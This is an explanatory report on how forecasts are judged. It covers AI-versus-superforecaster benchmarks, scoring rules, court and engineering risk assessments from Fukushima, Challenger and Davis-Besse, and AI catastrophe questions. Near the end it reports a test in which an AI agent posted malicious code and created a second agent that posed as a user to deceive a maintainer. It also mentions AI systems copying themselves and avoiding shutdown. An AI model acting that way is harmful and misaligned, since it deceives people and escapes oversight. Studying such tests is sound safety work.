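By 2025 the superforecasters and the models were answering different questions, because the superforecasters had forecast only once and new models kept arriving. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes how to adjust each score for the difficulty of the question. For market questions, the measure of difficulty is the Brier score of the market's own price. Subtracting this from a forecaster's Brier score shows how much better or worse than the market the forecaster did.

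Subtracting the market's score from the forecaster's also removes luck that the two share. Suppose a forecaster's probability is 30% and the market's probability is 25%. The forecaster's raw score is 0.49 if the event happens and 0.09 if it does not, a difference of 0.40. After subtraction, the scores are −0.0725 and 0.0275, a difference of 0.10, so the outcome affects the score a quarter as much.

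The adjustment is fair only if forecasters' advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. *The copier line* found instead that forecasters on average do better relative to the market when the market is unsure. But correcting for the mix of questions moved the superforecasters' adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. One of them, from the company Cassi AI, was the first system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute considers these questions the better test of human-like forecasting skill because they often concern new, one-off events.

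The human side of that comparison is small. According to *The copier line*, only 57 of the superforecasters' 90 market questions had settled by August 2026. Together, those 57 count as much toward the overall score as 521 dataset questions.

| Market questions | Average lead over the market price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 |
| Cassi AI | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 |

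The superforecasters' score and Cassi's differ by 0.0047. Judging by the width of the superforecasters' interval, they would need about 500 settled market questions for a true gap of that size to show up reliably, even if Cassi's score were known exactly. If Cassi's score were equally uncertain, each would need about 1,000.

The Forecasting Research Institute's own test gave a p-value of 0.41 for Cassi, which is almost no evidence against equal accuracy. With so few human forecasts, the data would also fit a modest lead for either side. The institute says that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and that the comparison with human forecasts from 2024 grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes that last point, objecting that constantly improving AI systems are being compared with human forecasts from a single point in time. The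 company has a commercial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound.

Early leads on the leaderboard have also disappeared. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on dataset questions in March 2026. By mid-April, after more questions had settled, three of the four had dropped below them.

The way the leaderboard presents its scores would encourage people to misreport their probabilities in a smaller contest. Since March 2026 it has used the Brier Index, which is (1 − √Brier score) × 100%, so higher is better. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds first called the index strictly proper, then corrected this after readers objected. With one question, the index rewards people for reporting 0% or 100%. They show that with ten independent questions,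 each with a 70% chance, the best report is already very close to 70%. The distortion is larger for rare events. If ten independent events each have a 10% chance and a forecaster gives them all the same probability, 0% gives the best expected index, because there is a 35% chance that none will happen and the index will be perfect. ForecastBench has hundreds of questions, so the distortion there is negligible.

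The institute announced a new round of superforecasts for autumn 2026, which would allow a direct comparison. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, published on 19 November, Alexander (2026) still cited the July result when he wrote that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions.

Metaculus compares people and AI systems by having them answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 1 December 2026) reported that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question. The two-sided p-value was 0.935, which implies a standard error of about 3 points, so the results are consistent with a lead of up to about 6 points for either team. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had a statistically significant lead of 20 points. A season of questions was enough to detect that lead,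 but it is too few to show which team is ahead now that the gap is small.

Small gaps in Brier scores hardly matter for most purposes. Someone who wants a forecast of an election or an interest rate loses little by choosing the slightly worse of two excellent forecasters. They are harder to dismiss when the subject is a rare disaster. The scores of the forecasters who said 1% and 10% differ by only 0.0081 on average, less than twice the gap between Cassi and the superforecasters, but one of them thinks the disaster is ten times as likely as the other does.

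## How courts and safety engineers have judged past risks

Courts and safety agencies have to judge from a single case whether somebody took too great a risk, because they can't wait for hundreds of independent disasters. They often do this years later, from whatever evidence survives. Their successes and failures are some guide to how well a panel would judge old forecasts.

### Negligence and the Fukushima tsunami

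In most legal systems, people are negligent if they fail to take a precaution that a reasonably careful person would have taken against a foreseeable harm. A harm can be foreseeable even if it is unlikely. Courts are supposed to judge people by what they knew, or should have found out, before the harm happened, even though people rarely sue unless the outcome was bad.

The American judge Learned Hand reduced the standard to a formula in 1947. Suppose a precaution costs B and would prevent a loss of L, which otherwise has probability P. Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

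B < P × L

which is the same as saying that P is above B/L. In the drawbridge experiment with mock jurors, this threshold was 10%. A court that applies the formula doesn't have to say what probability was justified, only whether it was above the threshold.

Even that can be hard, as the litigation over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant shows. In March 2011 a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the plant, and three reactors melted down. The argument about what the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), should have foreseen depends largely on two earlier pieces of work. In 2002 a Japanese government body published a long-term assessment that gave about a 20% chance of a large, tsunami-causing earthquake somewhere along the ocean trench off northeastern Japan within 30 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers used the assessment to model waves at the plant and got a height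 of up to 15.7 meters. The wave height came from this modeling and not from the 2002 assessment, which was about earthquakes, although JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling* (2025) attributes a similar figure to the assessment itself.

Forty-eight shareholders sued four former executives for the company's losses. They argued that the executives could have prevented the disaster by listening to research and taking measures such as putting an emergency power source on higher ground (Taipei Times, 2025). In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court agreed that the executives had failed to prepare properly and ordered them to pay 13.3 trillion yen, or $97 billion (Fortune, 2022). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that order because it found that the tsunami had not been foreseeable. *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over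 Fukushima disaster* (2025), an Associated Press story republished by MarketBeat, reports that the court did not consider the long-term predictions "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures. The shareholders said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

Prosecutors' claims of criminal negligence failed at every stage. The Standard's *Tokyo court upholds not guilty verdict for ex Tepco execs over Fukushima* noted that the acquittals were at odds with the 2022 damages ruling. The Supreme Court confirmed two of them in March 2025, according to CNIC's *Former TEPCO Management Not Responsible for Fukushima Nuclear Disaster*, an article from a Japanese citizens' group. (A third defendant had died.)

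| Date | Court | Case | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Damages | Executives liable |
| January 2023 | Tokyo High Court | Criminal | Not guilty |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Criminal | Not guilty |
| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Damages | Executives not liable |

A criminal conviction requires stronger proof than an award of damages, so the first two decisions in the table could both be right. The two damages rulings are harder to reconcile because they concerned the same executives and the same warnings.

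Hand's formula, an American test and not a rule of Japanese law, suggests how judges could read the warnings the same way and still disagree. With a loss of 13.3 trillion yen, a precaution costing 13.3 billion yen is worth taking if it removes a 0.1% chance of disaster. Putting backup power on higher ground might pass that test even if the warning was weak. But if only closing the plant would have worked in time, the precaution would have cost far more, and it would have taken a much stronger warning to justify it. Two judges could therefore agree that the evidence supported a 3% chance of such a wave within 30 years and reach opposite verdicts. "Pressing data" is also a threshold, but nobody can convert it into a probability. The legal scholar Yoichiro Hamabe, in *Focusing on ESG Could Prevent Disasters Like Fukushima*, asks how much liability directors should bear for accidents that are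 extremely unlikely but extremely damaging. Until courts settle that, we can't infer from their rulings what probability they think the evidence supported.

All of these judges knew about the tsunami, which could have biased them toward finding it foreseeable. Most of the courts sided with the executives anyway, so hindsight does not always decide a case. But courts never had to rule on companies that ignored similar warnings and happened to avoid disaster.

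Nobody could tell from the tsunami alone who had read the evidence correctly. The safety analysts Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014) argue in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* that, with only one such accident, nobody can rule out that it was a random occurrence of an extremely rare event. They note that some people would instead say the industry had underestimated this kind of risk.

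### Managers and engineers at NASA

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew on any one flight. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100 and managers at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

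Estimates of the chance of main engine failure varied just as widely. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000, while the engineers who reported to them said 1 in 300. Engineers at the manufacturer said 1 in 10,000, and an independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

Feynman wrote after the accident but relied mostly on evidence that existed before it, such as the record of other solid-fuel rockets like the Shuttle's two boosters. Of nearly 2,900 flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for a mature design, and that special care might bring the figure below 1 in 100, but not to 1 in 1,000. These rates are for a single rocket, so the risk for the Shuttle's two boosters is double.

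Feynman also allowed for undiscovered problems. The main engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with only three failures in the second half. He guessed that at least one new problem would appear in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine ran for about 500 seconds per mission, so this implied a 1 in 500 chance of a new problem per engine on each mission, before counting the known problems.

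Earlier flights had also produced warning signs when hot gas eroded the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints. Officials observed that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion showed that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint. He compared the officials' reliance on past successes to playing Russian roulette and taking comfort from surviving the first shot.

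Feynman put the chance of failure at "the order of a percent" and said it was difficult to be more accurate. This was a rough judgment of what the evidence supported, but it was precise enough to choose between the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 and the managers' 1 in 100,000. Under the quadratic rule, the engineers' estimate scores better if the justified probability was above the midpoint of the two, about 0.5%. Judges could therefore disagree about whether 1% or 5% was justified and still agree that the engineers had made the better forecast.

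The managers' figure was also easy to reject because they had little to support it. NASA argued in one document that, because the Shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

There is some doubt about what NASA had claimed. In the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, a later NASA official puts the agency's estimate before Challenger at 1 in 10,000. The engineers' forecast was also better than that estimate.

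### NASA's later reconstruction

Twenty-five years after the accident, NASA estimated the risk of past flights. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used a probabilistic risk assessment, a model that lists the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and adds up their probabilities. The model included what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights, and Hamlin adjusted it to represent the Shuttle at key points in its history, starting with the first launch.

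Benjamin and colleagues report that the NASA study put the chance of the first shuttle flight killing its crew at 1 in 12. The space history website collectSPACE reports the study's figures slightly differently, as 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, which ended with the Challenger disaster. Either way, the danger was about ten times what the engineers had thought and about 10,000 times what the managers had claimed.

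These are estimates of the risk as later understood, and nobody could have made them at launch. For example, a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply insulating foam to the Shuttle's external fuel tank. More debris then struck the orbiter, and the reconstructed risk rose by about 80%. The full danger became clear only in 2003, when a piece of foam made a hole in Columbia's wing and the Shuttle broke up on its return. Hamlin acknowledges that after 30 years it is easy to point to risks that are now obvious.

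Benjamin and colleagues tried to remove some of this hindsight. They lowered the model's figures for booster failure and debris strikes to the values NASA assigned after it had dealt with those problems, as if neither accident had happened. Just before Challenger's last flight, the risk was about 1 in 10 in the full reconstruction and about a fifth of that in the reduced version, so a detailed assessment in 1986 would have given about 1 in 50.

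That may be closer to the justified probability, but the reduced version still uses a modern model and most of what NASA learned in later flights. It also leaves out evidence that people had in 1986. The worn O-rings were a reason to think the boosters were more dangerous than the redesigned ones that replaced them. Someone who had taken those warnings seriously could have justified a figure above 1 in 50. At least one study from before the accident, the Weatherwax analysis, had put the risk at 1 in 35.

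Scoring the forecasts on outcomes gives a strange ranking. Suppose each of four forecasters had chosen one probability of disaster and used it for all 25 flights up to and including Challenger's. The table shows their average scores, where lower is better.

| Forecast for each flight | Brier score | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (managers) | 0.0400 | 0.46 |
| 1 in 100 (engineers) | 0.0393 | 0.19 |
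| 1 in 50 (reconstruction without the accidents) | 0.0388 | 0.18 |
| 1 in 10 (full reconstruction) | 0.0420 | 0.19 |

Even counting the loss of Challenger, the managers' estimate gets a better Brier score than the full reconstruction's. One disaster in 25 flights is a rate of 4%, which is closer in percentage points to the managers' figure than to the reconstruction's 10%. This does not refute the reconstruction, because a risk of 1 in 10 would still leave a 27% chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in 25 flights. Under the logarithmic rule, the managers score far worse than everyone else, but estimates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 score almost the same.

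NASA's two kinds of ruling serve different purposes. Designers of a new spacecraft can use the full reconstruction to judge how dangerous early flights are likely to be. But a panel that used it to grade the engineers would be blaming them for failing to predict what NASA learned later from two accidents.

### How close Davis-Besse came to core damage

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) estimates the risk from events that did no harm. A review committee recommended this kind of analysis in 1978, and the NRC set up a program to do it after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Analysts screen the reports that nuclear plants must file when something goes wrong. According to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025), plants filed 165 such reports in 2024, and analysts examined 24 of them more closely.

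The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two calculations. If an event such as a loss of outside power disturbed the reactor, analysts estimate the probability that it would have led to core damage. If equipment was only broken or degraded, they estimate how much the problem raised the probability of core damage while it lasted. The event generally counts as a "precursor" if the result is at least one in a million. It counts as a "significant precursor" if the result is at least one in 1,000.

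The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio is a well-documented case of degraded equipment. In early 2002 its owner, FirstEnergy, found that cooling water had been leaking through cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel, probably for six to eight years. Boric acid in the water had eaten a cavity in the steel, and over an area of about 16.5 square inches, only a stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure water inside.

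If the lining had burst, emergency pumps would have replaced the lost water, first from a tank and then by recirculating water from a sump on the floor of the building. Later in 2002 the owner found that loose paint and other debris could have clogged the sump, and that debris in the water could have destroyed the high-pressure pumps.

The NRC's *Final Precursor Analysis* (2005) estimates how much these defects raised the risk over the year before the discovery of the cavity. It first estimates the chance that the vessel would break open. The analysts already knew that the lining had held, but using that fact would have meant setting the chance of a burst to zero, so they treated the cavity's condition as uncertain. Experts estimated how large the cavity might have been a year earlier and how fast it could have grown, and a computer simulated many possible histories. The lining burst in about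 20% of them, though most of the breaks were small.

The second step is to estimate the chance that emergency cooling would then fail. For a large break, the analysts put the chance of a clogged sump at 20%, a middle value between estimates of 10% and 40%. The pumps might have kept working with less water than they were designed for, so the analysts assumed an 80% chance that a clogged sump would stop the cooling.

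The third step is to multiply the probabilities along each path to core damage. The unrounded chance of a large break was 2.6%, so the main path has a probability of

0.026 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0042

A further 1% chance that operators would fail to start recirculation raises the figure for large breaks to 0.0044. The analysts did the same for other break sizes.

| Size of break | Usual chance in a year | Chance with the defects | Core damage by the main paths |
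|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 0.000005 | 0.03 | 0.0044 |
| Medium | 0.00004 | 0.015 | 0.0012 |
| Small | 0.0005 | 0.17 | 0.0004 |

Small breaks were the most likely but contributed the least, because they leave operators more ways to cool the reactor. With minor paths included, the total is 0.0062. Subtracting the plant's risk in a normal year, 0.00006, leaves about 0.006, or 6 chances in 1,000. In a note to editors about the preliminary version, the NRC (2004) added that only four of the 18 significant events since 1979 had carried a higher risk, including Three Mile Island, where the core melted.

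This calculation estimates the risk using what was learned later, except for the fact that the vessel did not break. It includes the cavity, the debris and the pump defect, which the regulators did not know about. Analysts have to choose which facts to treat as if they could have turned out differently. The NRC varied how the cavity grew but not when it was discovered, although the plant might have run longer if cracks at another plant had not alerted the regulators.

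The analysts couldn't give a standard margin of error, so they changed their assumptions one at a time. Plausible changes produced estimates from about 2 in 1,000 to 3 in 100, a factor of 15. Even the lowest estimate was above the threshold of 1 in 1,000, so reviewers could dispute almost every input and still agree that this was a significant precursor.

### What the regulators knew in 2001

The NRC had also estimated the risk at Davis-Besse beforehand. In the fall of 2001, concerned about cracks in this type of reactor, it wanted the plant to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. FirstEnergy asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. In a letter to congressional auditors, the NRC (2004) put the added probability of core damage from those extra weeks at about 5 in a million.

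If the later analysis's 6 in 1,000 had been spread evenly over the year, seven weeks would account for about 8 in 10,000, or 160 times the NRC's estimate. Much of that gap comes from the sump and the pumps. For the damaged vessel alone, with everything else working normally, the later analysis gave about 6 in 10,000 for the year. Spread evenly, that is about 8 in 100,000 for seven weeks, still some 16 times the NRC's estimate.

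Whether the NRC made a bad forecast depends on which evidence counts. The auditors' consultants said its estimate was too low, mainly because it ignored corrosion. The NRC replied that corrosion on this scale "was not anticipated at the time". Six similar plants had found leaks without any corrosion, and the NRC's staff understood that FirstEnergy had cleaned the vessel's lid during earlier shutdowns. An internal NRC review later found that FirstEnergy's statements to the agency conflicted with other information, and that accurate information might have helped the NRC find the damage a few months sooner. A panel could reasonably rule that the evidence available to the regulators justified a low probability, and that the company's evidence justified a higher one.

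GAO's auditors and the NRC disagreed about what the forecast had been. The auditors thought the NRC had relied on a figure of about 5 in 100,000 per year, which was above its own guideline. The NRC answered that this was an intermediate step, and that the right figure was ten times lower because the plant would run for only seven weeks. The auditors had complained that the agency did not provide its written assessment until December 2002, a year after the decision. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* found that the agency's process lacked credibility and that the agency generally had not documented how it applied its guidance. If the NRC had written down its estimate and reasoning when it made the decision, much of this argument would have been unnecessary.

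### Why engineers agree more easily than judges

The NRC's method narrows disagreements by splitting one large question into many smaller ones. A reviewer who doubts the result can say which number is wrong. The NRC sends its preliminary analyses to its own staff and the plant's owner for comment. Some numbers can also be tested. At Davis-Besse, laboratory tests confirmed that debris would quickly ruin the high-pressure pumps.

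Research on expert judgment gives some support to this approach. In *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, Rae and Alexander (2017) conclude that expert estimates of safety risks plausibly deserve extra weight, but only when they concern well-understood local causes. How fast acid eats through steel is closer to that kind of question than whether a reactor will melt down. They also point out that experts who disagree can't all be accurate. The gap between the estimates of NASA's engineers and managers was therefore a warning that someone was badly wrong.

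However, agreement on a model can hide a shared mistake. For years the NRC modeled the sump as having a 0.005% chance of failing, a figure from a 1989 study. After new research on debris, analysts raised the figure to 60% for a large break anywhere in Davis-Besse's cooling system, even without counting the extra debris found at the plant. A panel of nuclear engineers meeting in the 1990s would probably have accepted the old number without much argument.

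Models also leave out accidents that nobody has thought of. Benjamin and colleagues compare later accidents with the first detailed study of reactor safety, from 1975, which predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 years of reactor operation. The world had three in about 15,000 years of operation (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), four times the predicted rate. Three accidents is a small sample, and the study covered only American reactors, but if its predicted rate had been right for reactors worldwide, the chance of three or more meltdowns would have been about 4%. At Three Mile Island, poor instruments kept operators from understanding what was happening, and at Chernobyl, operators took actions that risk models of the time did not cover.

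Early rockets show the same pattern. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the initial risk was about three times the known risk for the American Atlas and ten times for the Soviet Soyuz family. They found hardly any difference for the Delta, which engineers built from an older rocket after fixing its worst faults.

A panel can take account of this without using hindsight, as Feynman did when he allowed for surprises in the Shuttle's engines. If it was already known at the time of a forecast that new systems had usually turned out several times more dangerous than their designers calculated, that record was part of the evidence, and the justified probability should reflect it. How much to raise the probability is still a matter of judgment, and the record of rockets and reactors may be a poor guide for a technology with no close predecessor.

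## Which method suits questions about AI catastrophe

Nobody could convene a panel after human extinction, but plenty of people could after an AI agent broke into a bank. The best way to judge a forecast about AI therefore depends on what it is about. There are four kinds of question:

- **Extinction.** Will AI kill everyone by 2100? If it does, nobody will be left to judge the forecast.
- **Survivable catastrophe.** Will AI cause a disaster that kills a million people by 2040? Survivors could judge the forecast, but there may be only one such disaster, or none.
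- **Frequent lesser incidents.** Will an AI agent break into a company's systems next month? Such events can happen often enough to build up a record.
- **Averted risk.** Would AI have caused a disaster if nobody had acted on a warning? No disaster happened, and people disagree about why.

### Forecasts of extinction

In September 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% was a "not unreasonable" figure for the risk of human extinction, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). Suppose a forecaster who believes 10% will earn 1 − (q − X)², where q is the forecast and X is 1 if humanity dies out and 0 if it survives. This payment normally rewards honesty. But the forecaster can collect it only if people survive, which they think has a 90% chance, and in that case it equals 1 − q². They therefore expect

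0.9 × (1 − q²)

The forecaster's expected reward is highest when q, the reported probability of catastrophe, is zero. A forecaster who believes the probability is 99% still has an incentive to report zero, and so does one who wants a good reputation instead of money. Other proper scoring rules fail in the same way, because forecasters get their reward only if no catastrophe happens, in which case zero was the perfect answer.

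A forecaster scored against a ruling is also rewarded only if people survive, so the forecaster's best strategy is to report the average ruling they expect survivors to give. That number may be well above zero but, as with Clara and the urn, it need not match the probability the forecaster believes.

The simplest remedy is for a panel to rule, and the organizers to pay, within weeks of the forecast, as in reciprocal scoring. Organizers could also keep the outcome and reverse the order of payment. They would pay the forecaster 2q − q² at once and collect 2q back if people survive. Someone who believes the probability is p, and values money equally whether or not extinction follows, then expects to gain

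2q − q² − (1 − p) × 2q = p² − (q − p)²

which is highest when q equals p. If the unit is $1,000, a forecast of 10% brings in $190 now and a debt of $200 if humanity survives. This is a loan, so the organizers would have to add ordinary interest, or even someone who thought the risk was zero would want to borrow. It might work for a five-year forecast. For a forecast about 2100, most of the borrowers would have died of old age before the debt came due.

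### How much survival shows

A panel that meets after the deadline knows that humanity survived. Suppose its members were evenly unsure whether the evidence had supported 50% or 5%. Without knowing the outcome, they would rule 27.5%. Survival had a 50% chance if 50% was right and a 95% chance if 5% was right, so their confidence in 50% should fall to

(0.5 × 0.50) / (0.5 × 0.50 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 34%

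The average then falls to about 20.5%. Survival is weak evidence against the higher figure, and it hardly matters for smaller risks. A judge who gave equal weight to 3% and 0.38%, the median forecasts of experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, would lower their average only from 1.69% to 1.67%.

Survival also affects what forecasters report, even if the judges ignore it. Suppose a panel will discover whether 5% or 50% was the right probability and rule accordingly. A forecaster who considers the two equally likely, and who gets paid only if people survive, should report 20.5% instead of 27.5%. People are more likely to survive if 5% was right, so a payment is more likely to follow a ruling of 5% than a ruling of 50%.

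Some researchers doubt that survival is evidence at all. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) reviews 67 estimates of threats to humanity and describes an "anthropic shadow" over the historical record. We cannot find any event in our history that would have prevented us from existing, however likely it was. Anyone who checks whether humanity has survived will find that it has, so on this view survival can't show how large the risk was. Beard and colleagues note that Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom allowed for this effect when they estimated the danger from particle physics experiments, but that most such work leaves it out.

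Critics such as the philosopher Teruji Thomas deny that the missing catastrophes bias the record, and a simple example supports them. Someone tosses a coin to choose between two jars of pills. Half the pills in one jar are deadly, and one in 20 is deadly in the other. They swallow a pill and wake up the next morning. Although they could not have observed their own death, they should now put the chance that they chose the more dangerous jar at 34%, as the panel does with its higher figure. Survival was more likely with the safer jar, and they could have worked that out before swallowing the pill.

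The anthropic shadow is harder to dismiss for the distant past. Before humans evolved, nobody existed to predict whether an asteroid would prevent their evolution, and philosophers disagree about what people can infer from their own existence. That problem hardly arises for a forecast made in 2026 and judged a few years later by many of the same people.

The anthropic shadow does distort scores, however, because anyone who can check a record of extinction forecasts will find that none came true. The lowest forecasts will therefore always have the best Brier scores. A panel can treat survival as weak evidence, but it should ignore how these scores rank the forecasts.

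### Warnings that may have worked

Beard and colleagues point out that assessing a risk can change it, because people who take a threat more seriously may do more to prevent it. They generally treat estimates as assuming that people keep reducing the risk about as much as they did when the estimate was made, but that assumption is false if a warning leads people to do more.

Suppose an expert warns that a new AI system has a 40% chance of causing a disaster. The company spends six months on repairs, and no disaster follows. The warning may have been right and the repairs cut the risk from 40% to 1%, or it may have been a false alarm and the risk was 1% all along. The chance of no disaster was 99% either way, so the outcome doesn't favor either explanation, and the outcomes of a hundred more cases like this wouldn't either.

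If some companies ignored the warnings, comparing outcomes could separate false alarms from useful warnings. For lesser incidents, researchers could set up this comparison by repairing only a randomly chosen half of the vulnerable systems, but nobody can run that experiment on a warning about the whole world.

Scoring this expert on the outcome also gives them a reason to tone down the warning. Suppose the company will make repairs if the forecast is at least 10%. The table shows the expected Brier score (lower is better) if the warning is right.

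| Forecast | What the company does | Actual risk | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Makes repairs | 1% | 0.16 |
| 10% | Makes repairs | 1% | 0.02 |
| 1% | Nothing | 40% | 0.39 |

The expert does best by giving the lowest figure that still leads to repairs. Anyone deciding how much to spend on those repairs would then think the risk was a quarter of its true size.

A panel can estimate what the risk would have been if nobody had acted. If a spacecraft had deflected an asteroid, astronomers could calculate where the asteroid's old orbit would have taken it. No comparable calculation exists for AI, but if a company kept a copy of its system from before the repairs, the panel could have it tested. Finding a dangerous fault that the repairs had removed would support the warning.

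Any forecaster whose predicted disaster never happened can say the warning prevented it, much as Tetlock's experts said they had almost been right. Organizers can limit this excuse by asking in advance for two probabilities, one if people take specified precautions and one if they don't. If nobody takes the precautions and nothing happens, the forecaster can't credit the warning. If people take them, the organizers can score the first probability on the outcome and ask a panel to judge the second.

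### Near misses

If people survive a catastrophe, they can score the forecasts made before it. The logarithmic rule is a good choice because it heavily penalizes forecasters who said the risk was close to zero. But even a worrying risk may produce no catastrophe to score, since a disaster with a 0.4% chance each year has a 67% chance of not happening in a century. Beard and colleagues describe Gordon Woo's argument that analysts should study near misses and ask how they might have gone, because very rare events tend to be underrepresented in historical data. American regulators do this when they calculate how close a nuclear plant came to core damage.

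Analysts can also break a catastrophe into steps and multiply their probabilities. Martin Hellman, cited by Beard and colleagues, estimated the chance of nuclear war after a crisis like the one over Cuba in 1962 by multiplying the probabilities of four successive events. Breaking a risk into steps shows reviewers where they disagree, but their estimates may still differ enormously. Two estimates of the risk that experiments on flu viruses would cause a pandemic used the same simple model, yet one was more than ten million times the other. For the damaged reactor at Davis-Besse, plausible changes in the assumptions altered the result by a factor of only 15. But engineers had tested parts of that model in a laboratory, and an AI near miss might offer little to test.

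The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts use near misses to make AI companies pay for the risks they take. Courts would award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm in a way that shows it could have caused a catastrophe. The threat of ordinary damages does too little to deter companies from risking a catastrophe, because no company could pay for one that bankrupted it or brought down the legal system.

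For the company to expect to pay the full cost of the risk, the extra damages would have to be

(probability of catastrophe × loss) / probability of a near miss that reaches court

with both probabilities judged as of the day the company released the system. Suppose there was a one-in-a-million chance of a $100 trillion loss and a 5% chance of such a near miss. The expected loss is $100 million, so the extra damages would be $2 billion.

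Damages for near misses combine the two ways of judging, because a near miss has to happen before anyone pays, and the amount depends on what the evidence supported beforehand. They also require more of judges than negligence law does. Under Learned Hand's formula, a court need only decide whether the risk was above a threshold. Near-miss damages are proportional to the risk, so judges who disagreed about the probability of catastrophe by a factor of eight would disagree about the damages by the same factor. The judges would also know about the near miss, which could make the catastrophe seem more likely than it was.

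### Lesser incidents and early indicators

Some AI incidents are, or may soon be, common enough that forecasts of them can be judged by outcomes. Field (2026) reports in *'Sock puppets'* that, in a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on GitHub. It then created a second agent that posed as a user to persuade the code's maintainer that the change was reasonable. Organizers could ask forecasters each month how many incidents of certain types companies and testers will report. A few hundred settled questions could show who forecasts them well, though more would be needed if many incidents have the same cause.

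A forecasting record on short-term questions would be weaker evidence of who is right about extinction, since accuracy on such questions in the 2022 tournament had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk. The Forecasting Research Institute therefore looked for events that could happen sooner and would change people's estimates of existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes how 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics worked on this search for eight weeks in 2023. The typical skeptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31.

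The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so poor understanding was probably not why they still disagreed.

One of the best indicators Rosenberg and colleagues found was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, or a similar organization would conclude before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer would be expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair, with one person from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. In their example of a fairly informative indicator, both people give the event a 20% chance.

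| | Risk now | Risk if the event happens | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried participant | 25% | 6.2% | 29.7% |
| Skeptic | 1% | 3.4% | 0.4% |

The event would reassure the worried participant and alarm the skeptic. The groups generally wanted different evidence. The worried group's best indicators tended to be about research on making AI do what people intend, while the skeptics' tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways.

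Organizers can combine the two methods by using indicators. They can score forecasts of an indicator on whether it happens, and ask a panel to judge how much it should change the estimate of catastrophe. They can also check whether forecasters update as they said they would. A skeptic who said they would move to 3.4% but stayed at 1% would have to explain why. But if the best indicator closes only 5% of the gap between forecasters' estimates, most of the disagreement will remain in 2030.

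### METR's review of Anthropic's estimate

METR already judges whether an AI company's statements about risk match the company's evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, and in November it reviewed the corresponding part of the next report. That part covers the danger that AI will speed up AI research so much that nobody can keep up with the risks.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, stated that AI was making the company's research significantly faster. But Anthropic did not yet believe its research was moving twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes a private version, which METR also read, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. Anthropic thought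 this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The public statement was accurate by that measure, since 1.97 is below two, but it gave readers little idea how close the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

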